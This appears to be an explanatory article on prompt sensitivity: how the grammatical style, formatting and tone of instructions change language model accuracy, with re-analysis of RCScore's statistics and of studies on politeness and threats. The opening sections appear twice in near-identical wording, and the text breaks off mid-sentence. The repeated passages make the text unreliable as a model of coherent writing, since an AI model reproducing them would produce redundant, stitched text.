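# How the phrasing of an instruction changes language model answers, and whether consistent answers are more accurate

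## What is the style of an instruction, and why could it change an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The text a user supplies, called the prompt, usually contains a problem and an instruction for what to do with it. People can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and a model that solves a problem under one phrasing sometimes fails under another. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters to anyone who relies on a single answer, and for measuring models, because published test scores often rely on one fixed wording. It also raises the question of whether a model that responds similarly across phrasings gets more answers right.

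Suppose a language model is given this problem. A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 of the rolls; how many are left? The problem is followed by either "Solve the problem step by step." or "Could you solve the problem step by step?", two wordings used in *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025). A person takes them as the same request, and the correct answer is 25 either way. To the model they are different input, which produces different numbers at every later stage of the computation. The model's answer usually stays the same, but sometimes it changes.

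### Formatting, paraphrase and instruction style

Studies of prompt sensitivity change quite different things, and their results do not carry over from one to another automatically.

Formatting is the appearance of a prompt: capital letters, spaces, line breaks, colons, and whether answer options are labelled A, B, C or 1, 2, 3. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) builds its formats from six such components, so "Question:" in one version becomes "QUESTION-" in another.

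A paraphrase changes the words of the problem, which is riskier because few paraphrases are exact. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words or structure. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can report the same fact about the same animal, but "chihuahua" and "dog" are not always interchangeable, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may like dogs in general. In a mathematics problem, a similarly small difference in meaning can change the correct answer, in which case a changed response is not a model error.

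Restyling an instruction changes only the grammatical form of the request, not the problem or its layout. Jang and colleagues compare a command, a question, a statement and an exclamation, placing each after the unchanged problem and keeping the main verbs ("solve", "suggest") the same. Freely written rewordings usually change more than grammatical form. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines prompts for models that grade other models' output, sorts the differences between such rewordings into six dimensions, including syntax ("Compare" versus "Your task is to compare") and the role that the prompt assigns to the model.

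### Benchmarks

To measure any of this, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. The tester inserts every problem into the same template, a fixed wording of the instruction. Jang and colleagues use four benchmarks:

- AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students.
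- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, much like the one about the rolls, with 1,319 of them in its test set.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, from which Jang and colleagues removed the answer options.

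AIME has far fewer problems than GSM8K, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on AIME and by less than a tenth of a point on GSM8K.

### Early evidence that wording matters

The first systematic measurements predate chat models. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. The researchers wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, with several wordings for each kind, and counted how often two wordings produced the same completion. BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same completion 61.1% of the time, even though it could choose only from a list of candidate answers. It correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the sentence used "was born in", but gave Madagascar when the sentence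 used "is native to".

In the same work, consistency and accuracy rose together for each model, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82. But a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact is perfectly consistent, and it was right only 23.1% of the time. Elazar and colleagues also trained a model for consistency. When they combined this with ordinary language training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the language training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. Training can therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, even if the two are correlated in models not trained for consistency.

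In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested grammatical form by writing matched sets of prompts as questions ("Do you find this movie review positive?"), statements ("You find this movie review positive.") and commands ("Tell me if you find this movie review positive."). Questions and commands usually scored higher than statements, sometimes by a lot. On one set of film reviews, the small instruction-trained model OPT-IML 1.3b averaged 92.8% with questions, 92.3% with commands and 64.3% with statements. Neither questions nor commands did best in general. A related model, OPT 1.3b, did best with questions on that set (88.0%) and worst with questions on another (58.4%, against 71.9% with statements). I don't think style alone explains the lower scores for statements, because "You find this movie review positive" contains no request, and only the answer choices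 after it make the task clear.

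## What is the style of an instruction, and why could it change an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The text a user supplies, called the prompt, usually contains a problem and an instruction for what to do with it. People can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and a model that solves a problem under one phrasing sometimes fails it under another. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters to anyone who relies on a single answer. It also matters when measuring models, because published test scores often rest on one fixed wording. This raises the question of whether a model that responds similarly across phrasings gets more answers right.

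Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 59. The question is followed by either "Solve the problem step by step." or "Could you solve the problem step by step?" *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) uses both wordings. A person takes them as the same request, and the answer is 25 either way. But they are different input to the model, so the numbers differ at every later stage of its computation. The model's answer usually stays the same, but sometimes it changes.

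### Formatting, paraphrase and instruction style

Studies of prompt sensitivity change quite different things, and a result about one kind of change need not hold for another.

Formatting is the appearance of a prompt: capital letters, spaces, line breaks, colons, and whether answer options are labeled A, B, C or 1, 2, 3. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) builds its formats from six such components, so "Question:" in one version becomes "QUESTION-" in another.

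A paraphrase changes the words of the problem itself, which is riskier because few paraphrases are exact. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning but possibly different words or structures, then shows how easily their meanings can diverge. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can report the same fact, but they may not be equivalent to someone who dislikes chihuahuas and likes dogs in general. In a mathematics problem, a similarly small difference can change the correct answer, in which case the model should not be faulted for changing its response.

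Restyling an instruction changes only the grammatical form of the request, not the problem or its layout. Jang and colleagues compare instructions written as a command, a question, a statement and an exclamation. They put each instruction after the same problem and keep its main verbs ("solve", "suggest") fixed. Freely written rewordings usually change more than grammatical form. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines prompts for models that grade other models' output, sorts the differences between such rewordings into six dimensions, including syntax ("Compare" against "Your task is to compare") and the role that the prompt assigns to the model.

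### Benchmarks

To measure any of this, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. The tester inserts every problem into the same template, a fixed wording of the instruction. Jang and colleagues use four benchmarks:

- AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students.
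- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, much like the one about the rolls, with 1,319 of them in its test set.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, from which Jang and colleagues removed the answer options.

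Because the benchmarks differ in size, one AIME problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, while one GSM8K problem accounts for less than a tenth of a point.

### Early evidence that wording matters

Researchers measured this effect systematically before today's chat models existed. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. The researchers wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, with several patterns for each kind, and counted how often two equivalent patterns produced the same completion. BERT-large, the most consistent model, produced the same completion 61.1% of the time, even though it could choose only from a list of candidate answers. It correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the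 sentence used "was born in", but gave Madagascar when the sentence used "is native to".

Elazar and colleagues also found that consistency and accuracy rose together for each model, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82. But a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact is perfectly consistent, and it was right only 23.1% of the time. When the researchers trained a model for consistency alongside ordinary language training, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the language training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

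Two years later, in *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested grammatical mood by writing matched prompts as questions ("Do you find this movie review positive?"), statements ("You find this movie review positive.") and commands ("Tell me if you find this movie review positive."). Questions and commands usually worked better than statements, sometimes by a lot. On one set of film reviews, the small instruction-trained model OPT-IML 1.3b averaged 92.8% with questions, about the same with commands, and 64.3% with statements. Neither questions nor commands were consistently best. A related model, OPT 1.3b, did best with questions on that set (88.0%) but worst with questions on another (58.4%, against 71.9% with statements). The weaker results for statements are probably not purely an effect of style, because "You find this movie review positive" isn't a request,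 and only the answer choices after it make the task clear.

The largest differences came from formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. That was the gap between the best and worst formats on the most affected task. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, the median gap was 7.5 points. On one task, just changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised the score from 61.4% to 71.4%. The gaps were smaller in newer models, but Seleznyov and colleagues still found differences of 8 to 10 points on some tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two leading models of 2025.

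### How one token can redirect a solution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

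Every factor depends on the full prompt, including the instruction, and on every token so far.

A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes sampling more likely to pick less probable tokens, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling from the unaltered probabilities produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it, whereas greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because the most probable next token does not always lead to it.

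In the baker example, with invented numbers, the token "The" has a probability of 41% after the command and "7" has 40%. After the question, "The" has 40% and "7" has 41%. Greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, therefore writes "The" after the command and "7" after the question. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for all later tokens, so one solution starts by restating the story and the other starts by multiplying. Both may arrive at 25, but their intermediate sentences differ, so different mistakes are possible in each.

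*LoopCD* (2026) records a real case of this kind, although the cause was a new decoding method rather than a new wording. With ordinary greedy decoding, the solution to a problem about a wire began "The original piece of wire was 4 feet long" and reached the correct answer. The new method changed the first token from "The" to "4", and the solution then began by correctly converting 4 feet into 48 inches but reached a wrong answer. The method changed the first token in about 1.2% of the solutions examined.

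Changes much smaller than a reworded instruction can also alter an answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) kept the prompt fixed, used greedy decoding, and varied only the type and number of graphics processors and how many problems ran at once. These choices alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with limited precision the order affects the rounding. In one example, the leading tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on. Across twelve hardware set-ups, the AIME accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes very long solutions, had a standard deviation of about 9 points. For two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was just under 2 points. Computing with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation on AIME. A difference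 between two single runs with different instructions may therefore come from how the models were run rather than from the wording.

A long text is likely to contain a few near-ties, even though they are uncommon at any one token. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared ordinary greedy output with output from a faster procedure that should in principle match it exactly. The outputs matched in 94% of cases. Every divergence occurred at a near-tie, where the top two logits differed by at most 0.023, and only 1.1% of all positions had a gap that small. The median gap was 3.0, which makes the leading token about twenty times as probable as the runner-up. If 1.1% of positions are near-ties, a 300-token solution has about three. A new instruction presumably shifts the logits by more than rounding does, and so could change the leading token at more positions.

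Many of these forks are harmless. In that comparison, two thirds of the diverged texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the original. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) also predicts that most alternative tokens change only the surface of a text, but proposes that a few individual tokens can change the outcome.

### What happens inside the model

This explains how a small shift spreads, but not why two equivalent prompts produce a shift at all. If a model worked only from a prompt's meaning, style would make no difference. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) offers one view, that the wording of a prompt not only states the task but also helps determine which task the model infers.

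There is good evidence that models keep track of surface form. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested each problem in eight formats, combining two options for capitalization with two options for each of two kinds of spacing, and used greedy decoding. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems step by step, it gave at least two different answers to 75% of them with no worked examples in the prompt, and to 37% with four. Format had little effect on the three people who answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. Two almost never changed an answer, and the third changed answers even more often when the format stayed the same.

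Kang and colleagues then looked at the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt at each layer. They took the final layer's embedding at the last token of the prompt, just before the response starts, and compressed it to four numbers, one for each main direction of variation. From these four numbers, a linear classifier identified which of the eight formats the prompt had used with over 99% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Pairs of formats that were further apart in the embeddings led to the same answer less often, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.64 depending on the task.

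Kang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to separate form from meaning, and that this failure causes the inconsistency. The first claim is well supported, at least for formatting, but the data don't establish the second. The quoted correlations come from whichever layer gave the strongest result for each task; averaged over all layers, they range from −0.11 to −0.46. More importantly, formats that differ in more ways tend both to lie further apart in the embeddings and to disagree more often, so the amount of formatting change could drive both without one causing the other. Elazar and colleagues had found that their models' embeddings also grouped by sentence pattern more than by subject matter, yet for nearly all the models the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with consistency, so a model can encode a sentence's form without that form affecting its answer.

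Testing whether a prompt changes the output through the model's internal states requires intervening on those states. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes one way to do this: learn a mapping from the states under one prompt to those under another, swap the mapped states in, and check whether the output changes to match. Evidence about spaces and capitals also can't be assumed to apply to commands and questions. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), which includes a small experiment on instruction wording, suggests that the explanation may not be simple. It gave Llama-3.2-3B one counting task in five phrasings. The correct count was 10, but the original phrasing produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. Just before a late layer that helps produce the wrong count, the model's internal state pointed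 to 10 under both the original phrasing, which produced 14, and a "how many" phrasing, which produced 10. Under another phrasing, the state pointed to 8 but the output was still correct. The researchers reported the five cases separately and did not propose one mechanism to explain them all.

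## How much does accuracy move when only the instruction style changes?

Jang and colleagues tested their four instruction styles on ten open models. Each instruction follows the unchanged problem and has two sentences. The first is about solving the problem, and the second is about using the blank form below it, which has a line for the solution and a line for the answer. The first sentences are:

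- Statement (declarative): "The problem should be solved step by step."
- Question (interrogative): "Could you solve the problem step by step?"
- Exclamation (exclamative): "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"
- Command (imperative): "Solve the problem step by step."

The four types come from a standard grammar of English, and the instructions have a similar variety of words. But the types aren't equally natural, since hardly anyone would write the exclamation to get a problem solved. People also make requests in ways that none of the four covers. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which classifies the prompts of real users, has separate categories for incomplete sentences and for raw input.

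Jang and colleagues tested three models from Google's Gemma 3 family, four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and three from Meta's Llama 3. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The sizes range from 3B to 72B. All ten models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model answered all four benchmarks in all four styles, with both greedy decoding and a temperature-1.0 setting that Jang and colleagues call beam search. That makes 320 accuracy figures, apparently from one run each, since they mention no repeats. The table gives a few of these figures, in percent.

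| Model and benchmark | Decoding | Statement | Question | Exclamation | Command | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B, AIME | beam | 30.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, AIME | greedy | 20.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3-27B, AIME | beam | 30.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, AIME | beam | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, MATH-500 | beam | 64.0 | 63.0 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 6.8 |
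| Llama 3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | beam | 6.1 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GSM8K | beam | 78.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GSM8K | greedy | 79.8 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, GSM8K | beam | 92.3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.6 |

Most of these rows show unusually large gaps. Under beam search, the median gap between a model's best and worst style was 6.7 points on AIME (two problems), about 2.5 on GPQA-Diamond, 2.0 on MATH-500 and about 1.5 on GSM8K. The GPQA-Diamond scores are hard to interpret because, without the answer options, no model got more than 8.6% of the questions right (17 of 198).

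### No style is best throughout

Under beam search, the exclamation came first in 10 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks, the command in 9, the question in 7 and the statement in 5. Styles tied for first in the other 9. The best style can also change with the decoding method for the same model. On AIME, Qwen 2.5-72B did best with the statement under beam search and with the question under greedy decoding.

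When scores are averaged over all ten models, the four styles differ by at most 1.5 points on every benchmark and under both decoding settings. On AIME under beam search, for example, the ten models together solved 44 of 300 problems with the statement, 42 with the question, 45 with the exclamation and 43 with the command. These data give no reason to prefer commands to questions in general. Particular styles may still affect particular models, depending on how many of the gaps for individual models are more than chance.

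### Testing the 16.7-point gap

The abstract of *RCScore* reports that instruction style can shift accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. That figure comes from Qwen 2.5-72B on AIME, where the model solved 9 of 30 problems (30.0%) when the instruction was phrased as a statement and 4 (13.3%) when it was phrased as an exclamation.

Both styles used the same 30 problems, so the right test is one for paired answers. The exact McNemar test ignores every problem that the model got right both times or wrong both times, since those can't favor either style. Let $b$ be the number of problems solved only with the statement and $c$ the number solved only with the exclamation. If style makes no difference, each of these $b + c$ problems is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. For $b > c$ it is

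$$p = 2 \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

The published totals give only the difference, $b - c = 5$. The evidence for an effect of style is strongest if the model solved no problem with the exclamation that it missed with the statement, so that $b = 5$ and $c = 0$. Five fair coin tosses all land on the same side with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, so even in this case the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Any other overlap gives weaker evidence. The p-value is 0.125 with $b = 6$ and $c = 1$, and 0.27 if the model solved no problem under both styles ($b = 9$, $c = 4$).

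This still makes the gap look more significant than it is, because it is the largest of many. Four styles make six pairs, so the beam-search half of the experiment contains 240 comparisons, 60 of them on AIME, and we should expect a large gap somewhere among them. Suppose Qwen 2.5-72B had an independent 22.5% chance, its average score, of solving each AIME problem. Across four runs with the same prompt, the best and worst would then differ by 4.7 problems on average, almost the five observed. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes repeated runs more alike than that, but the calculation shows that a gap of five problems out of 30 establishes little. Under greedy decoding, the same model solved six problems with the statement and six with the exclamation. The results table does show a 16.7-point gap, but that gap is poor evidence that style matters.

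### A gap that is hard to put down to chance

The results for Llama 3.2-3B on GSM8K are better evidence that instruction style affects accuracy, because GSM8K has far more problems. The model scored 71.8% with the exclamation and 78.4% with the command, a much smaller gap of 6.6 points.

How many more depends on whether Jang and colleagues used the full test set of 1,319 problems, which they don't state. They can't have used the common subset size of 500, because each problem would then count for 0.2 points and every accuracy would end in an even digit. Many of the GSM8K figures, such as 88.3% and 87.9%, end in odd digits. The full set fits all the figures, and so would a subset of 1,000, though nothing suggests they used one.

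With 1,319 problems, the two accuracies correspond to 947 and 1,034 correct answers, a difference of 87. Even if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, the McNemar p-value would be below 0.001. If errors under the two styles were independent, which is a more realistic but still cautious assumption, about 496 problems would be answered correctly under only one style, and the p-value would be about 0.0001. Multiplying that by 240, a strict correction for selecting one comparison from all those under beam search, gives about 0.03. The errors surely overlap more than independence implies, since hard problems are hard under any instruction, and more overlap makes the evidence stronger.

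So this gap is probably real, but it doesn't show that exclamations lower accuracy for models in general. Qwen 2.5-7B also did worst on GSM8K with the exclamation (82.5%, against 88.3% with the question), but five of the ten models did best with it. Llama 3.2-3B's gap mostly disappeared under greedy decoding, where its four scores lie between 78.0% and 79.8%.

### The Style Sensitivity Index

To compare models and benchmarks, Jang and colleagues combine the four accuracies into one number, the Style Sensitivity Index:

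$$\text{SSI} = 5 \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\mu} + 0.05 \cdot (\max - \min),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the four accuracies in percent, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and max and min are the highest and lowest. A higher index means that accuracy varies more with style.

Llama 3.2-3B on AIME under beam search has the highest index in the experiment, at 4.23. It solved only one, zero, two and three problems, for accuracies of 3.3%, 0%, 6.7% and 10.0%. These have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 3.73, so the first term of the index is $5 \times 3.73 / 5.0 = 3.73$ and the second is $0.05 \times 10.0 = 0.5$.

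Nearly all of that index comes from dividing by a mean close to zero. If all four accuracies were 45 points higher, the index would be 0.87. Chance alone also produces high values when accuracy is this low. A model with a constant 5% chance of solving each of 30 problems would average an index above 3 over four runs, even if style had no effect. The index can also be misleadingly low. Gemma 3-12B solved one AIME problem under every style with greedy decoding, so its index was exactly 0, which indicates perfect stability.

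This makes the index a poor basis for ranking benchmarks. Under beam search, it averages 1.83 on AIME, 1.02 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.18 on MATH-500 and 0.13 on GSM8K. Jang and colleagues suggest that complex, open-ended tasks amplify the effect of phrasing. But the benchmarks with higher averages also have fewer problems, and the models got very little right on the top two. Smaller samples and lower mean accuracy would produce the same ranking even if style had no effect. Some published index values also don't match the printed accuracies. On AIME under beam search, the formula gives 2.16 for Qwen 2.5-72B and 2.10 for Llama 3.1-8B, but the published values are 2.42 and 2.39. The raw accuracies, shown with the number of problems, are more informative than the index.

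### Politeness, insults and threats

Changing a prompt's tone is less purely a change of style than changing its grammatical form, because a compliment or a threat also adds content. But researchers have studied tone more, often with repeated runs, which *RCScore* lacks.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), an early English-language test, used eight levels of politeness. They ranged from "Could you please" to a command with an insult attached, with a bare command at level 4 and "You are required to" at level 3. GPT-4 scored highest at level 4 (79.1%) and lowest at level 3 (73.9%), according to the summary in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). The politest and rudest prompts scored less than a point apart. Because the best and worst results came from adjacent levels, politeness itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

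Changing an instruction's wording can greatly affect accuracy on particular questions without changing the average much. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" by putting each GPQA-Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times per wording. On some questions GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points, in favor of "please" on some and of "I order you" on others. Over the full set the differences balanced out. The 60-point differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because they are the most extreme among nearly 200 questions. But if the 100 repeats were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be at most 7 points, so picking out the extremes can't explain a difference of 60.

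In a 2025 experiment that drew attention for seeming to show that rudeness helps, Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prefixes to 84.8% with very rude ones such as "Hey gofer, figure this out," a difference of two questions. A t-test across the ten runs gave a tiny p-value, but all ten runs used the same 50 questions, so the test can only show that GPT-4o reliably scores higher on these questions when the prompt is rude. Testing whether the advantage extends to other questions requires treating the questions, not the runs, as the sample. If rude prompts corrected two answers and spoiled none, McNemar's test, which does this, would give a p-value of 0.5.

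The same researchers repeated the test in February 2026 and reported the results in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). GPT-4o now scored 82.2% with very polite prefixes and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the gap had almost disappeared. The neutral version, which ranked in the middle the first time, scored lowest at 80.4%. Tests across runs again found significant differences, this time with both the very polite and very rude versions ahead of neutral. The original pattern had been highly significant across ten runs, but it did not hold in the repeat test.

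*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reused some of the prefixes from the earlier 2025 study on a much larger set of 1,446 questions from six subjects, with three tones, three models and ten runs. It also tested for differences across questions, which is the appropriate way to generalize. Four of the 54 comparisons within a subject were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law, and the largest difference was 3.2 points. Very rude prompts usually did slightly worse than the others, the reverse of the earlier result.

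Cai and colleagues conclude that tone effects fade when subjects are pooled. The effects do shrink, with no pooled difference above 2 points, but three of the 18 pooled comparisons are still significant, a larger share than before pooling. Very rude prompts lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the humanities questions by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1), so a small average effect in that model seems likely.

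### When the average moves too

Average effects are larger in some tests. In the second part of their 2026 work, Dobariya and Kumar tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They added flattery and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you") to the five tones they had used earlier. A few months later, they ran the same models on a question set built the same way, but told the models to reason step by step and used new prefixes of nearly equal length (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy among the seven tones, in percent.

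| Model | First experiment | Gap (points) | With step-by-step reasoning | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 to 81.3 | 2.1 | 87.8 to 89.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2 to 82.4 | 11.1 | 86.2 to 87.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 to 90.7 | 1.3 | 87.7 to 90.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 to 73.0 | 12.5 | 85.3 to 88.2 | 3.0 |

In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test to compare prompt styles question by question. Flattery lowered the model's accuracy by 10.4 points relative to neutral prompts and threats lowered it by 6.7, both with p-values below 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons. Polite and mildly rude prompts didn't differ significantly from neutral. GPT-5-nano scored lowest with threats, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with them.

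Both large gaps were much smaller in the later experiment. Step-by-step reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the prefixes also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Kumar and Dobariya also report enough detail to test one of the remaining gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 17 more questions right with the neutral prefix than with the rude one. It got 25 questions right only with the neutral prefix, so it got 8 right only with the rude one. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.005. Since this is the largest gap among 21 pairs of tones, a strict correction for multiple comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.1.

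Even that difference may not be due to tone. The rude prefix begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is a request for a short answer and contradicts the instruction to reason step by step. On one physics problem, the model used 435 tokens after the rude prefix, applied a standard formula and got the answer wrong. After the neutral prefix it used 10,358 tokens, worked through a full derivation and got it right. Response length varied far more than accuracy in all four models, with the shortest average 13% to 44% below the longest. A prefix can thus change a response a lot without changing most final answers.

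Wording can also affect whether a model follows instructions, which is separate from accuracy. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that cues such as "This is urgent" change which of several directives a model prioritizes. *Imperative Interference* (2026) reports that commands in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, reinforce one another in English but compete in Spanish.

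Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured both answers and instruction-following. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format other programs can read. They worded the instruction four ways without changing its demands, and ran each wording three times. Most models usually chose the same category under every wording. Llama 3-8B's agreement often exceeded 90%, but its replies contained usable JSON 95% and 96% of the time with two of the wordings and only 15% and 28% of the time with the other two.

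## How is consistency between responses measured?

Some measures of consistency compare the text of whole responses, and others compare only the answers. These can give different results for the same model. In the news-sorting experiment, for example, Llama 3-8B's answers were consistent but the format of its replies was not.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model gives these responses to the baker problem, whose correct answer is 25.

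| Instruction style | Response |
|---|---|
| Statement | The baker makes 84 rolls and sells 59, so 25 are left. |
| Question | The baker makes 84 rolls and sells 59, so 35 are left. |
| Exclamation | Multiply 7 by 12 to get 84, then subtract 59. Answer: 25. |
| Command | After selling 59 of the 84 rolls, a baker still has 25. |

The response to the statement is right. The response to the question differs from it in one digit and is wrong, while the response to the exclamation shares only three numbers with it and is also right.

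### Comparing texts with RCScore

RCScore, a measure by Jang and colleagues, takes two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is the average of three parts, called Structurality, Lexicality and Coherence.

Structurality compares grammar. It matches sentences in one response with the sentences closest in meaning in the other, using a tool called BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model (here RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT) to represent every token as an embedding that depends on its context. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. A parser then labels each word with its part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. Leaving aside the main verb itself, "The baker sells rolls" contains three such patterns: a determiner attached to a noun, a noun as the subject of a verb, and a noun as the object of a verb. "The baker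 sells fresh rolls" contains the same three plus an adjective attached to a noun. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members in both together, which here is 3/4. Structurality averages this over all matched sentences:

$$\text{Struct} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(s,t) \in M} \frac{|G(s) \cap G(t)|}{|G(s) \cup G(t)|},$$

where $M$ is the set of matched sentence pairs and $G(s)$ is the set of patterns in sentence $s$. The words themselves play no part in this step, so "The tailor mends shirts" scores a perfect 1 against "The baker sells rolls".

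Lexicality compares vocabulary in two ways and gives each half the weight. The first uses TF-IDF, which turns a text into a list of word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare across a collection of texts. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order makes no difference to it. ROUGE-L does depend on order: it finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

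$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}, \qquad \text{Lex} = 0.5 \cdot \text{cosine} + 0.5 \cdot \text{ROUGE-L}.$$

The responses to the statement and the command have 12 words each and share six of them. If every word has equal weight, their cosine similarity is 6/12, or 0.50. The longest series of words that both have in the same order is four words long ("the", "84", "rolls", "25"), so ROUGE-L is 4/12, or 0.33. The average of the two scores is 0.42.

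Coherence compares how the responses arrange their content. The method cuts each response into chunks and matches the chunks by BERTScore and TF-IDF. It then computes four numbers:

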